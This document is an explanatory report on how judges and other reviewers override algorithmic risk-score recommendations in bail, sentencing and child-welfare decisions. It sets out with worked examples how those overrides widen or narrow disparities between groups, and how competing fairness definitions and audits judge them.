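# Human Overrides of Algorithmic Predictions: Their Effect on Group Disparity and How Well Audits Detect It

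## Risk scores, recommendations and human overrides

Courts, child protection agencies, banks and employers use statistical models that turn facts from a person's record into a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, such as a missed court date, harm to a child or a default on a loan. A person usually makes the final decision, and lawmakers often require this. Crootof, Kaminski and Price note in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that over forty government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithmic decisions or human oversight of them.

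The *reviewer* is the person who sees the model's output and then decides. An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the action a rule assigns to the score. Overrides are common in some settings, and they can affect some people more often than others. They can make the gap between groups wider or narrower than it would have been under the model alone.

### One bail case, from record to decision

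After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies about 38,000 of these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends.

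In one defendant's report, the tool starts from recorded facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges, and whether the defendant was already on probation, parole or pretrial release. It assigns points to each fact and adds the points into two totals, up to 73 for missing court and up to 30 for a new arrest. It then converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. This defendant scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest.

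A fixed table then converts the scores into a *recommendation*. This is release without conditions for the lowest scores and release with regular check-ins, by phone or in person, for middle scores. A 6 for new arrest leads to a recommendation of detention whatever the other score, which happens in about 16% of cases. For this defendant, the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins.

The report also included information that the scores don't use. The defendant was homeless, and the charge was endangering the welfare of children. An officer from the city's pretrial services agency had recommended something harsher than the table did, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness, and that the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges. The officer may have counted the pretrial release twice, since it was already an input to the scores. The judge could follow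 the table, the officer or neither. Judges in the city generally made their decisions based on this report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail.

A risk score is an estimate, while the recommendation based on it is a policy that somebody wrote. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American tools, shows the difference clearly. It uses nine facts about age, charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence, according to *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts adopt it. The PSA makes no recommendation itself, so local officials must write a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision, as APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains. In Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using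 the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a person with a 5 for missing court (69% likely to appear) and a 4 for new arrest (68% likely to stay arrest-free) is placed in release Level 2. APPR's grid doesn't include detention, because the law determines who is eligible for it and judges use the grid only after deciding on release.

The same estimate can therefore lead to different recommendations in different places, and a county that redraws its grid changes its override rate even if its judges behave as before. Where to draw the lines is a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue in *Man and Machine* (2026) that data cannot settle whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk. A lower threshold flags more people who would not reoffend but misses fewer who would.

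Recommendations also seem to influence judges separately from the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests this may be because judges who follow a recommendation bear less of the blame if the case goes wrong.

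### Harsh, lenient and policy overrides

A *harsh override* is a decision more severe for the person than the recommendation, and a *lenient override* is one less severe. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges made harsh overrides in 12% of cases with a release recommendation and lenient overrides in 54% of cases with a detention recommendation. Release recommendations were about five times as common, so lenient overrides were only nearly as common as harsh ones overall, at roughly nine and ten per hundred defendants.

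Some of those harsh overrides may not have been quite what the judge intended. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail, so whether a case appears as an override can depend on whether the defendant had the money.

The override rate also depends on whose recommendations are counted. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that judges in a large southeastern county departed from 47% of the recommendations made by pretrial services staff. The staff recommended detention in 78% of cases, although the PSA matrix has no detention option. Nine in ten departures were releases, and a judge who released someone against the staff's advice may still have followed the matrix.

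Some departures from a score follow policy rather than a reviewer's own judgement. In the federal probation system, officers score each person under supervision on 15 factors, and the total places the person in one of four risk levels. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, examined 58,524 of these assessments and found that officers had changed the level in 9%. About two-thirds of the changes were policy overrides, which judicial policy provides for when a person belongs to a listed group, such as sex offenders or people with severe mental illness. The rest were discretionary, and officers must justify those fully in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

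Officers changed the level of 11% of the white people in the study and 6% of the Black people. Nearly all of that difference came from policy overrides (8.0% against 3.6%), while discretionary override rates were similar (3.1% and 2.8%). An auditor who combined the two types would look to officers' attitudes for an explanation, when most of the difference comes from the policy and who falls under it.

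Other systems build the exception into the recommendation. Under Arizona Courts guidance, certain charges, such as robbery, or a violence flag from the PSA lead directly to a recommendation of maximum release conditions. A judge who follows that recommendation makes no override, even if the person's two scores were low.

### What a decision log holds

The *decision log* is the stored record of each case. A complete log contains the score, the recommendation, the final decision, the reviewer's identity and any stated reason. The mid-Atlantic data come close to this. They include every factor behind the scores, the recommendation, the judge, the defendant's race, gender and age, the form of release, and any missed court date or new arrest among those who went free. The researchers had to collect and code the written reports separately to learn what other information the judges had. The judges'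 reasons were even harder to obtain, so the researchers inferred them from patterns in the decisions and a survey of the judges.

Even when reviewers state their reasons, the recorded override category can be misleading. Federal probation officers type their reasons as free text. Cohen and colleagues classified that text by computer and found that 45% of the 3,121 overrides recorded as discretionary were made on policy grounds.

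Relevant facts may also be missing from the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for rulings that no good simple model of that magistrate's habits could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers then read hearing records and charging papers for a sample of these rulings. They traced every ruling in the sample to a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the court data lacked. This suggests, but does not prove, that the detail drove the ruling, since a reader looking for something distinctive will find it in most files.

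Facts that reach the reviewer but not the model are *private information*. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, *X* stands for the recorded facts, *U* for relevant facts outside the record, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The model's prediction depends only on *X*, while the judge's depends on all three. An override could come from any of them, and the judge may be unable to tell which. Private information in the broad sense therefore includes much that is worthless. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which judges' decisions varied with the results of a local football team.

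### Disparity, discrimination and base rates

A *disparity* is a difference in decisions or errors between groups, whatever its cause. For example, judges may detain one group more often than another. Calling this discrimination means claiming that group membership itself, or a rule the law forbids, produced the difference. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) treat the whole legal problem as one of attributing a gap to its source, which might be the decision rule, the outcome the designers chose to predict, the data they fed in, or differences between the groups that existed before anyone made a decision.

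The last possibility depends on the *base rate*, the share of a group that would have the bad outcome if nothing were done. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in one group would miss court if released, and 30 of every 100 in another. A judge with perfect foresight who detained exactly those people would apply one standard to everyone, yet detain the second group at 1.5 times the rate of the first. If the judge detained both groups at the same rate, the first group would be held to a stricter standard. Detention rates alone therefore can't show whether a judge applies the same standard to both groups.

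Differences in base rates between groups can reflect disadvantage. A group may miss court more often because its members have less money for transport or less freedom to leave work, and a rearrest rate depends partly on where the police patrol. A judge who applies the same standard to everyone can still pass these disadvantages along.

The log alone is also not enough to calculate the base rate, because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as censoring, in which earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. In the notation of Angelova and colleagues, let *D* be 1 if the judge releases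 the defendant and 0 otherwise, and let *Y\** be 1 if the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest when free. The log records the outcome only as the product *Y* = *D* × *Y\**. A zero can therefore mean either that a released defendant came to court and was not rearrested, or that the defendant was detained and *Y\** is unknown.

Estimating detained people's outcomes from those of released people with similar records fails if judges detained the others because of something outside the record. Sometimes no similar person was released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people under arrest for murder may be ineligible for release. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm runs from 0% to 98% between the extremes of assuming that no detained defendant would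 have misbehaved and that all of them would have.

Outcome data are also missing unevenly across the two kinds of override. A lenient override that goes wrong puts a missed court date or an arrest in the file, but an unnecessary harsh override leaves no record that it was unnecessary, so a judge who detains too readily never sees evidence of the mistake.

### Two expectations of human review

Some expect reviewers to correct the model's errors. According to Crootof and colleagues, lawmakers want a person involved because experts have tacit knowledge that is hard to translate into code, can bend a rule when a case calls for it, and can handle unfamiliar situations. For example, a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. On this view, an override draws on information that the reviewer has and the model lacks, and it may remove an unfairness that the model would otherwise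 have passed on.

Others expect overrides to bring back the human bias the model was meant to remove. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are bad at recognizing when an algorithm is wrong, and cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more punitively than white defendants with the same score. This evidence is troubling but not decisive by itself, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge may properly consider.

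There is evidence for both expectations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) contrasts Kentucky, where judges disregarded lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, with Virginia, where judges' departures spared young people the longer sentences that the tool would have led to. Judges can differ even within one courthouse, since Angelova and colleagues found that about a tenth of the judges they studied improved on the algorithm while the rest did worse. Which expectation holds depends on whether reviewers add mostly *U* or mostly *ε*. This is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer everywhere.

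A fairness check on the model reveals little about the decisions people finally receive. Suppose the model recommends release for 80 of every 100 people in each of two groups, so it passes a test for equal recommendations. Judges then override 6% of these release recommendations in one group and 12% in the other, and make no lenient overrides. Releases fall to about 75 and 70, a gap of about five points that no test of the model could have found. CCC's workshop report *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that fair recommendations may not lead to fair decisions unless the decision maker strictly follows them. A model that fails a fairness check may also still leave people better off than unaided human decisions did. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can pass every check at once.

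Kleinberg and colleagues observe that an override brings back the ambiguity of human motives, but that proper records let an investigator see exactly where it happened. An investigator with those records can try to determine when overrides widen or narrow a gap between groups, why reviewers depart from recommendations, and whether judges, caseworkers, loan officers and recruiters differ in this. The investigator also needs to know which statistical tests can distinguish bias from private information, what those tests miss, and which definition of fairness to rely on when two give opposite verdicts on the same decisions.

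## How overrides widen or narrow a gap between groups

Overrides change a gap through three quantities: how often the tool recommends the harsher action for each group, how often reviewers soften that recommendation, and how often they harden the milder one. Suppose a tool recommends detention for a share *R* of a group and release for the rest. Reviewers make lenient overrides in a share *l* of the detention recommendations and harsh overrides in a share *h* of the release recommendations. The share of the group in detention is then

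*R*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *R*)*h*

The first term counts the detention recommendations that reviewers followed and the second counts the harsh overrides. Collecting the terms in *R* turns the expression into *h* + *R*(1 − *h* − *l*). If *h* and *l* are the same for two groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's cancels the stand-alone *h* and leaves

gap in decisions = gap in recommendations × (1 − *h* − *l*)

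The factor 1 − *h* − *l* is the chance of detention after a detention recommendation (1 − *l*) minus the chance of detention after a release recommendation (*h*). It measures how much the recommendation matters to the final decision.

### A worked example

Suppose the tool recommends detention for 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 points. In both groups, reviewers release 30% of the people the tool recommends detaining (lenient overrides) and detain 10% of the people it recommends releasing (harsh overrides). Of every 100 people in group A, reviewers detain 35 of the 50 with a detention recommendation and 5 of the other 50, for a total of 40. In group B, they detain 14 of 20 and 8 of 80, for a total of 22. The gap falls to 18 points, which is 0.6 times its original size.

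Now suppose reviewers treat group A more severely, with harsh overrides at 30% and lenient ones at 20%, and treat group B as before.

| Detention rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations alone | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Same override rates for both groups | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Harsher overrides for A | 55% | 22% | 33 points |

Of those 33 points, 18 would remain if reviewers treated A as they treat B. The extra harsh overrides in A add 10 (a rate 20 points higher, on half the group), and the missing lenient ones add 5. The split depends on the baseline, and applying A's override rates to B instead divides the 33 points into 15, 16 and 2. An auditor who reports how much of a gap reviewers "caused" ought to name the baseline.

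Equal override rates narrow the gap by moving every group towards the same detention rate, *h*/(*h* + *l*), which is 25% here. Group A's rate starts above 25% and falls, while Group B's starts below it and rises, so part of the narrowing comes from detaining more people from B. The gap narrows even if the reviewers have no insight into the cases. A reviewer who ignored the tool and decided every case by coin toss would have *h* = *l* = 50% and a factor of zero, which would close the gap completely.

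In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, *h* was 12% and *l* was 54%, which gives a factor of 0.34. If judges there had overridden recommendations at those rates in every group, any gap between groups would have been about two-thirds smaller in their decisions than in the recommendations, while the overall detention rate would have risen only from about 16% to 17%.

Different patterns of overrides can change a gap by the same amount. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that they narrowed the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the tool alone to 9%. They could have done this by overriding at the same rates for both groups, with *h* + *l* = 55%, or by making fewer overrides concentrated on one group.

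Overrides can narrow the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio between the groups' rates. If reviewers in the example made only lenient overrides, releasing 30% of the people recommended for detention in each group, the detention rate would fall from 50% to 35% in group A and from 20% to 14% in group B. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 21, but group A's rate would still be 2.5 times group B's.

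### Why the raw override rate misleads

The simplest audit measures how often reviewers override the tool in each group. This rate is *Rl* + (1 − *R*)*h*, so it depends on *R* as well as on the reviewers. In the example where reviewers treat both groups equally, it is 20% for group A (15 lenient and 5 harsh overrides per hundred people) and 14% for group B (6 lenient and 8 harsh). The rates differ because the tool recommends detention more often for A, and reviewers override a larger share of detention recommendations than of release recommendations.

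Overrides can also widen the gap between groups when both have the same total override rate. Suppose the tool recommends releasing half of group A, and reviewers detain 28% of those people but never release anyone the tool recommends detaining. The override rate for A is then 14%, the same as for B, but 64% of group A is in detention and the gap in detention rates has grown to 42 points.

Separating harsh from lenient overrides fixes most but not all of this, because one recommendation can cover several scores. Say the tool recommends detention at scores of 5 and 6, and a judge releases half the people with a 5 and a tenth of those with a 6, regardless of group. If three-quarters of group A's detention recommendations are for people with a 6, but a quarter of group B's are, the judge's lenient override rate is 20% for A and 40% for B. The formula still holds within each score, which is a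 good reason to calculate *h* and *l* separately for each score when the log has enough cases.

### Reviewers who each treat groups alike

A gap can also open when no reviewer treats the groups differently, if one group's cases go more often to a stricter reviewer. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20% of each group, and two judges each release a quarter of those people. Of the people the tool recommends releasing, Judge 1 detains 5% and Judge 2 detains 30%. Overall, Judge 1 detains 19% of each group and Judge 2 detains 39%.

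If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B appear before Judge 2, 35% of A and 23% of B are detained. The recommendations had no gap and neither judge added one among their own defendants, yet the combined gap is 12 points. A pooled log would also show harsh override rates of 25% for A and 10% for B, which looks like bias in the individual decisions.

In Kentucky, Albright found that judges with more Black defendants responded less to lenient recommendations. Stevenson had studied the same Kentucky reform earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*.

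Comparing defendants before the same judge would separate this composition effect from unequal treatment by individual judges, but it wouldn't settle whether race played a part. A judge may follow the tool less because of who lives in the county and still treat everyone in that court equally harshly. For the defendant, the result is the same as if the judge had discriminated, because the other court would probably have released someone with the same record.

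The two-judge calculation assumes that each case stays with its judge, but job applicants can go elsewhere. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulated a job market of 50 employers. Some hired from two groups in proportion, and the others hired the applicants with the highest scores. When *k*% of employers adopted the proportional policy, the market could move far less than *k*% of the way to the result it would reach if all of them did. If applicants also took employers' policies into account when choosing where to apply, the two groups could end up at largely separate employers. The model is deliberately simple, with one score per applicant, and the paper presents it as a warning to auditors who look at one employer at a time.

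### Selective compliance

One can also start from what reviewers would have decided without the tool, rather than from its recommendation, and ask when its advice changes their minds. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) showed in *Rethinking Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fair model can become harmful through what they call selective compliance, in which the reviewer accepts the advice for some people and keeps to their own judgement for others.

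Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people who would all stay out of trouble if released. Judges alone release 50 from group A and 60 from group B. A model recommends releasing 70 from each, so it has no gap and is more accurate than the judges. If the judges follow the model for group B but ignore it for group A, they release 50 and 70, which doubles the gap from 10 to 20. If the 70 released from group B include the original 60, nobody is worse off than when judges decided alone, but only group B, which already had the higher release rate, has benefited.

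This requires the reviewer to trust the model more in some cases than in others. If judges gave its advice half the weight in every case, they would release 60 from A and 65 from B, and the gap would halve. Some evidence suggests that people do use a steady weight. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which participants averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's in constant proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

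Evidence from hiring and lending staff is mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found that decision-makers' preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with a tool as without one, which fits a steady weight. They also report that decision-makers followed a discriminatory tool more often when its preferences matched their own, which is closer to selective compliance.

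### Compliance-robust fairness

A designer usually can't know in advance which advice a reviewer will take. Ge and colleagues therefore ask for a model that is *compliance-robustly fair*, meaning that the gap between groups is never larger than it would be if the reviewer decided alone, whichever of the model's recommendations the reviewer follows. Their main measure of the gap compares how favourably each group's deserving members are treated, which is one of several definitions of fairness based on errors.

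They proved that a model has this property if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's own gap is no larger than the human's.
2. For every type of person in the disadvantaged group, the model is at least as favourable as the human.
3. For every type of person in the advantaged group, the model is no more favourable than the human.

A type is a combination of recorded facts, and the second and third conditions must hold for every type, not just on average. If the model were more generous than the human to even one type in the advantaged group, the human could follow it for that type alone and widen the gap. When the conditions hold, any mixture of the human's and the model's decisions treats the disadvantaged group at least as well as before and the advantaged group no better than before. The first condition prevents a gap from opening in the other direction.

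In the example, the model that would release 70 from each group fails the third condition, while a model that would release 60 from each passes. A model that would release 70 from A and 60 from B also passes, because its gap of 10 in A's favour is no larger than the judges' original gap. It frees ten more harmless people than the 60–60 model, but an auditor who tested it alone would call it unfair.

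Under this protection, the model may correct the human only where the human is too hard on the disadvantaged group or too easy on the advantaged one. If judges are too hard on group B, the advantaged group, the model has to repeat their mistake, so ten people from B who could safely go home stay in jail. If the human's decisions have no gap between groups, the only model that qualifies is an exact copy of the human, which is useless as advice.

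Ge and colleagues proved that a robust model can still improve on the human's accuracy as long as the human's decisions have some gap and at least one correctable mistake. The usual requirement that the model be fair by itself can make this impossible. In one version of their counterexample, 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group deserve the favourable decision, and the human gives the groups scores of 90% and 5%. A robust model can raise the 5% to 10%, which improves both accuracy and fairness. A model with no gap has to give both groups the same score. The best such score is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with the human's 0.09.

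That extreme example shows only that the conflict can happen. How often it happens depends on how far apart the groups are and how good the human already is. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of fairness definitions, a model can be at least as fair as the human when tested alone and still fail to be compliance-robust.

### The simulation with Virginia judges

Ge and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice using sentencing records from Virginia, which introduced a tool in July 2002 to identify people with felony convictions who were unlikely to reoffend and could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) had found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to higher-risk defendants and shorter ones to lower-risk defendants.

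The simulation used 15,106 sentences from before the tool to estimate what each judge would have done alone, and 7,327 later ones to estimate when each judge followed its advice. It then replaced the real tool with three alternatives and compared the results with the judges' unaided decisions, for 170 judges:

- The most accurate model improved accuracy a good deal but made decisions less fair for 54% of judges.
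- A model built to be fair by itself improved both measures on average, but reduced fairness for 14% of judges and accuracy for 27%.
- The compliance-robust model helped almost every judge on both measures. Fairness fell for 2 of the 170, by a negligible amount that the authors put down to estimation error.

The real tool had reduced accuracy and fairness for nearly every judge. The decisions of 21 judges became less fair under every model except the robust one. As the theory predicts, these judges followed a more lenient recommendation more often when the defendant was white.

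The 14% is probably the most useful number here, because it concerns a model that would have passed an ordinary fairness check. But all of these figures assume that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases in which they followed the old one. The mathematical guarantee doesn't need that assumption, though it does require knowing what the judge would have decided alone, which the simulation had to infer. It counted a judge as seeing a defendant as low risk if the sentence was well below the guidelines, such as six months or less in jail when they called for prison. A judge might give such a sentence out of mercy or because of a plea agreement, without considering the defendant low risk. If the estimate of what judges would have decided alone is off by up to 2 percentage points for any type of defendant, the guarantee weakens, and the gap produced by the judge and tool together could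 exceed the judge's own by up to 8 points.

The guarantee also assumes that each decision is the model's, the one the judge would have made without the score, or something in between. It doesn't cover cases where seeing a score makes a judge's decision harsher than either, which could happen when a high score alarms an undecided judge.

The simulation built a separate robust model for each judge, so two defendants with the same record could receive different recommendations because they came before different judges. Many courts adopted these tools to prevent such differences. The model must also treat the two groups differently, and the law may not allow a sentencing tool to use race.

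### When a tool leaves group membership out

The usual response to that legal worry is to remove group membership from the model. If the model decides alone, this reduces differences in the decisions that otherwise similar people receive. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, showed that it can have the opposite effect when a biased person makes the final decision.

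Suppose a reviewer wants to predict accurately but starts with an exaggerated belief about how much two groups differ. The reviewer thinks group A scores 20 points below group B on some test, when the true difference is 5. A group-blind prediction gives the average for everyone with the same recorded facts, regardless of group. If that average is higher than the reviewer expected, the reviewer raises the estimates for A and B by the same amount, so the difference stays at 20 points. Separate predictions for each group give the reviewer evidence about the difference itself. A reviewer who gives these predictions 80% of the weight and the initial belief 20% ends up, on average, with a difference of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

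| Difference between otherwise similar people | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 0 points | 5 points |
| Biased reviewer decides with the model's help | 20 points | 8 points |

The simple version of the argument assumes that the reviewer is equally unsure about both groups and learns only from the prediction for the current case. It also assumes that the reviewer's bias is a mistaken belief, since a prediction can't correct a dislike of group A.

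Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The preliminary analysis suggests that participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, and that the separate averages corrected this. Participants did not seem to rate women lower than men with the same profile, so the reason wasn't quite the one in the model.

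## Fairness definitions and what they say about an override

Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair decision, and an auditor can reach opposite verdicts on the same overrides depending on which definition they use. Adding outcomes to the earlier worked example shows how. The tool recommends detention for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, reviewers release 30% of the people the tool recommends detaining and detain 10% of those it recommends releasing.

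Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and call a score high if it leads to a detention recommendation. In both groups, 50% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score would fail if released, meaning they would miss court or face a new arrest. The reviewers know only the score, so they can't tell who would fail.

In group A, 300 people would fail if released. Reviewers detain 400 people, of whom 180 would have failed and 220 would not, and release 600, of whom 120 fail. In group B, 180 people would fail if released. Reviewers detain 220 people, of whom 78 would have failed and 142 would not, and release 780, of whom 102 fail.

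| Measure | Group A | Group B | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 40% | 22% | Harsher on A |
| Detention rate at a high score | 70% | 70% | Equal |
| Detention rate at a low score | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| Detention rate of people who would not fail | 31% | 17% | Harsher on A |
| Release rate of people who would fail | 40% | 57% | Harsher on A |
| Failure rate of released people | 20% | 13% | More lenient to A |

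In the formulas below, *G* is the group and *S* is the score. As before, *D* is 1 for release and 0 for detention, and *Y\** is 1 if the person would fail if released.

### Equal decision rates and equal treatment at equal score

The simplest definition compares decisions alone:

Pr(*D* = 0 | *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | *G* = B)

The groups' detention rates in the example differ by 18 points, which violates this definition. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give reasons for still using it. Outcomes may be missing or badly measured, while anyone can see detention rates. Defendants are also better off released, whatever they would go on to do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal rates a natural goal in hiring or admissions, where a law may require proportionate numbers, but hard to justify when predicting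 reoffending. If base rates differ, equalizing detention rates means holding one group to a stricter standard.

Most audits of overrides start with a different definition, because the decision log holds everything it needs:

Pr(*D* = 0 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) for every score *s*

The example satisfies this definition, which is appealing because two people with the same score get the same treatment. But the value of that equal treatment depends on the quality of the score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are accurate on average for each group. The bank can then apply one cutoff to everyone and still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who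 live in risky neighbourhoods.

The same score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence that some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason. An audit that compares men and women with equal scores would count those lenient overrides as favouritism towards women, although the judges are correcting an error in the tool.

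### Equal error rates

This definition starts from what people would have done:

Pr(*D* = 0 | *Y\** = 0, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | *Y\** = 0, *G* = B)

Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y\** = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y\** = 1, *G* = B)

In the example, a harmless person in group A is almost twice as likely to be in jail as a harmless person in group B, even though the reviewers treated people with the same score the same way in both groups. The difference arises because 250 of the 700 harmless people in A have a high score, compared with 100 of the 820 in B.

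The news organisation ProPublica made this kind of comparison famous in 2016, when it reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high COMPAS score. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as the perspective of the innocent defendant, who cares about the chance of release and not about how well the score works on average. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that error rates may matter more to applicants, particularly where the decision rule affects how people behave.

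Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on the distribution of risk within each group as well as on how reviewers treat people. If one group has more people near or above the cutoff, applying the same accurate standard to both groups will lead to more mistaken detentions in that group. Equalising the rates then means treating some low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or some high-risk people in the other as low-risk.

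### Two meanings of the same true risk

Many researchers would agree that people with the same true risk should receive the same decision. They disagree about what true risk is.

One meaning is a probability. Let *μ* be a person's chance of failing given everything a decision maker could know, including group membership where it helps the prediction. Fairness then requires

Pr(*D* = 0 | *μ*, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | *μ*, *G* = B)

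Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, estimate each person's risk from all the recorded facts and then compare decisions while controlling only for that estimate. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The gap was much larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded fact, because such a regression leaves out any difference that arises through a recorded fact, even one that has little to do with weapons.

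Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this meaning with a cost calculation. If detention costs *c* and preventing a crime is worth *b*, detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least *c*/*b*. If the benefit is twice the cost, the cutoff is 50% for everyone. They accept that the cutoff might reasonably differ if detention did more social harm in one group than in another.

True risk can also mean what the person would actually do. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compare release rates for white and Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. In New York City, judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, and on the most conservative estimate 4.2 points of that gap remained in this comparison. Because a defendant either would or would not commit misconduct, this measure is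 a weighted average of the racial gaps in the two error rates.

The two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about the example. If the score captures everything anyone could know, the reviewers give the same treatment to people who have the same probability of failing. But by Arnold and colleagues' measure, about 15 points of the 18-point gap between the groups are unwarranted.

The two meanings differ on who should bear the burden of imperfect prediction. Under the first, a reviewer who can't tell harmless high scorers from the rest does nothing wrong by detaining some of them. Under the second, the problem is that harmless people in A are detained for resembling others who would fail, and more often than harmless people in B. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, and Arnold and colleagues count it as discrimination even when the reviewer's beliefs about the groups are accurate.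 This standard is demanding for an individual reviewer, who would have to know more than the record contains to meet it.

Detention doesn't always prevent the outcome, which complicates the second meaning. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort defendants into four types by what they would do under each decision. Some would commit a new crime only if released, some whatever the judge decides, some never, and some only if detained. Under *principal fairness*, detention rates must be the same for both groups within each type:

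Pr(*D* = 0 | type, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | type, *G* = B)

In the numerical illustration of principal fairness, the judge detains 80% of those who would offend whether or not they were detained and 20% of those who never would, in both groups. Overall detention rates differ, at 50% for the first group and 44% for the second. Among people who go on to commit a crime, the judge had detained 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, because the first group has more people who would offend regardless of detention. If detention always prevents failure, only two types remain and principal fairness becomes equal error rates, so the A/B example does not satisfy it.

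*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies the idea to an experiment in which judges saw the PSA in some cases but not in others. For each type, it compares the largest difference between groups when judges saw the score with the largest difference when they didn't. If the difference is smaller with the score, showing it made the decisions fairer.

### Equal outcomes among borderline cases

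The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. A lender prejudiced against one group would lend only to its exceptionally safe applicants, so its loans to that group would do unusually well. The same reasoning applies to bail if one looks at the people a reviewer only just decided to release:

Pr(*Y\** = 1 | borderline, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y\** = 1 | borderline, *G* = B)

If borderline releases fail less often in group A, the reviewer is holding A to a stricter standard. The definition covers mistaken beliefs as well as hostility, since Becker's original account included employers who did not know what a group could do.

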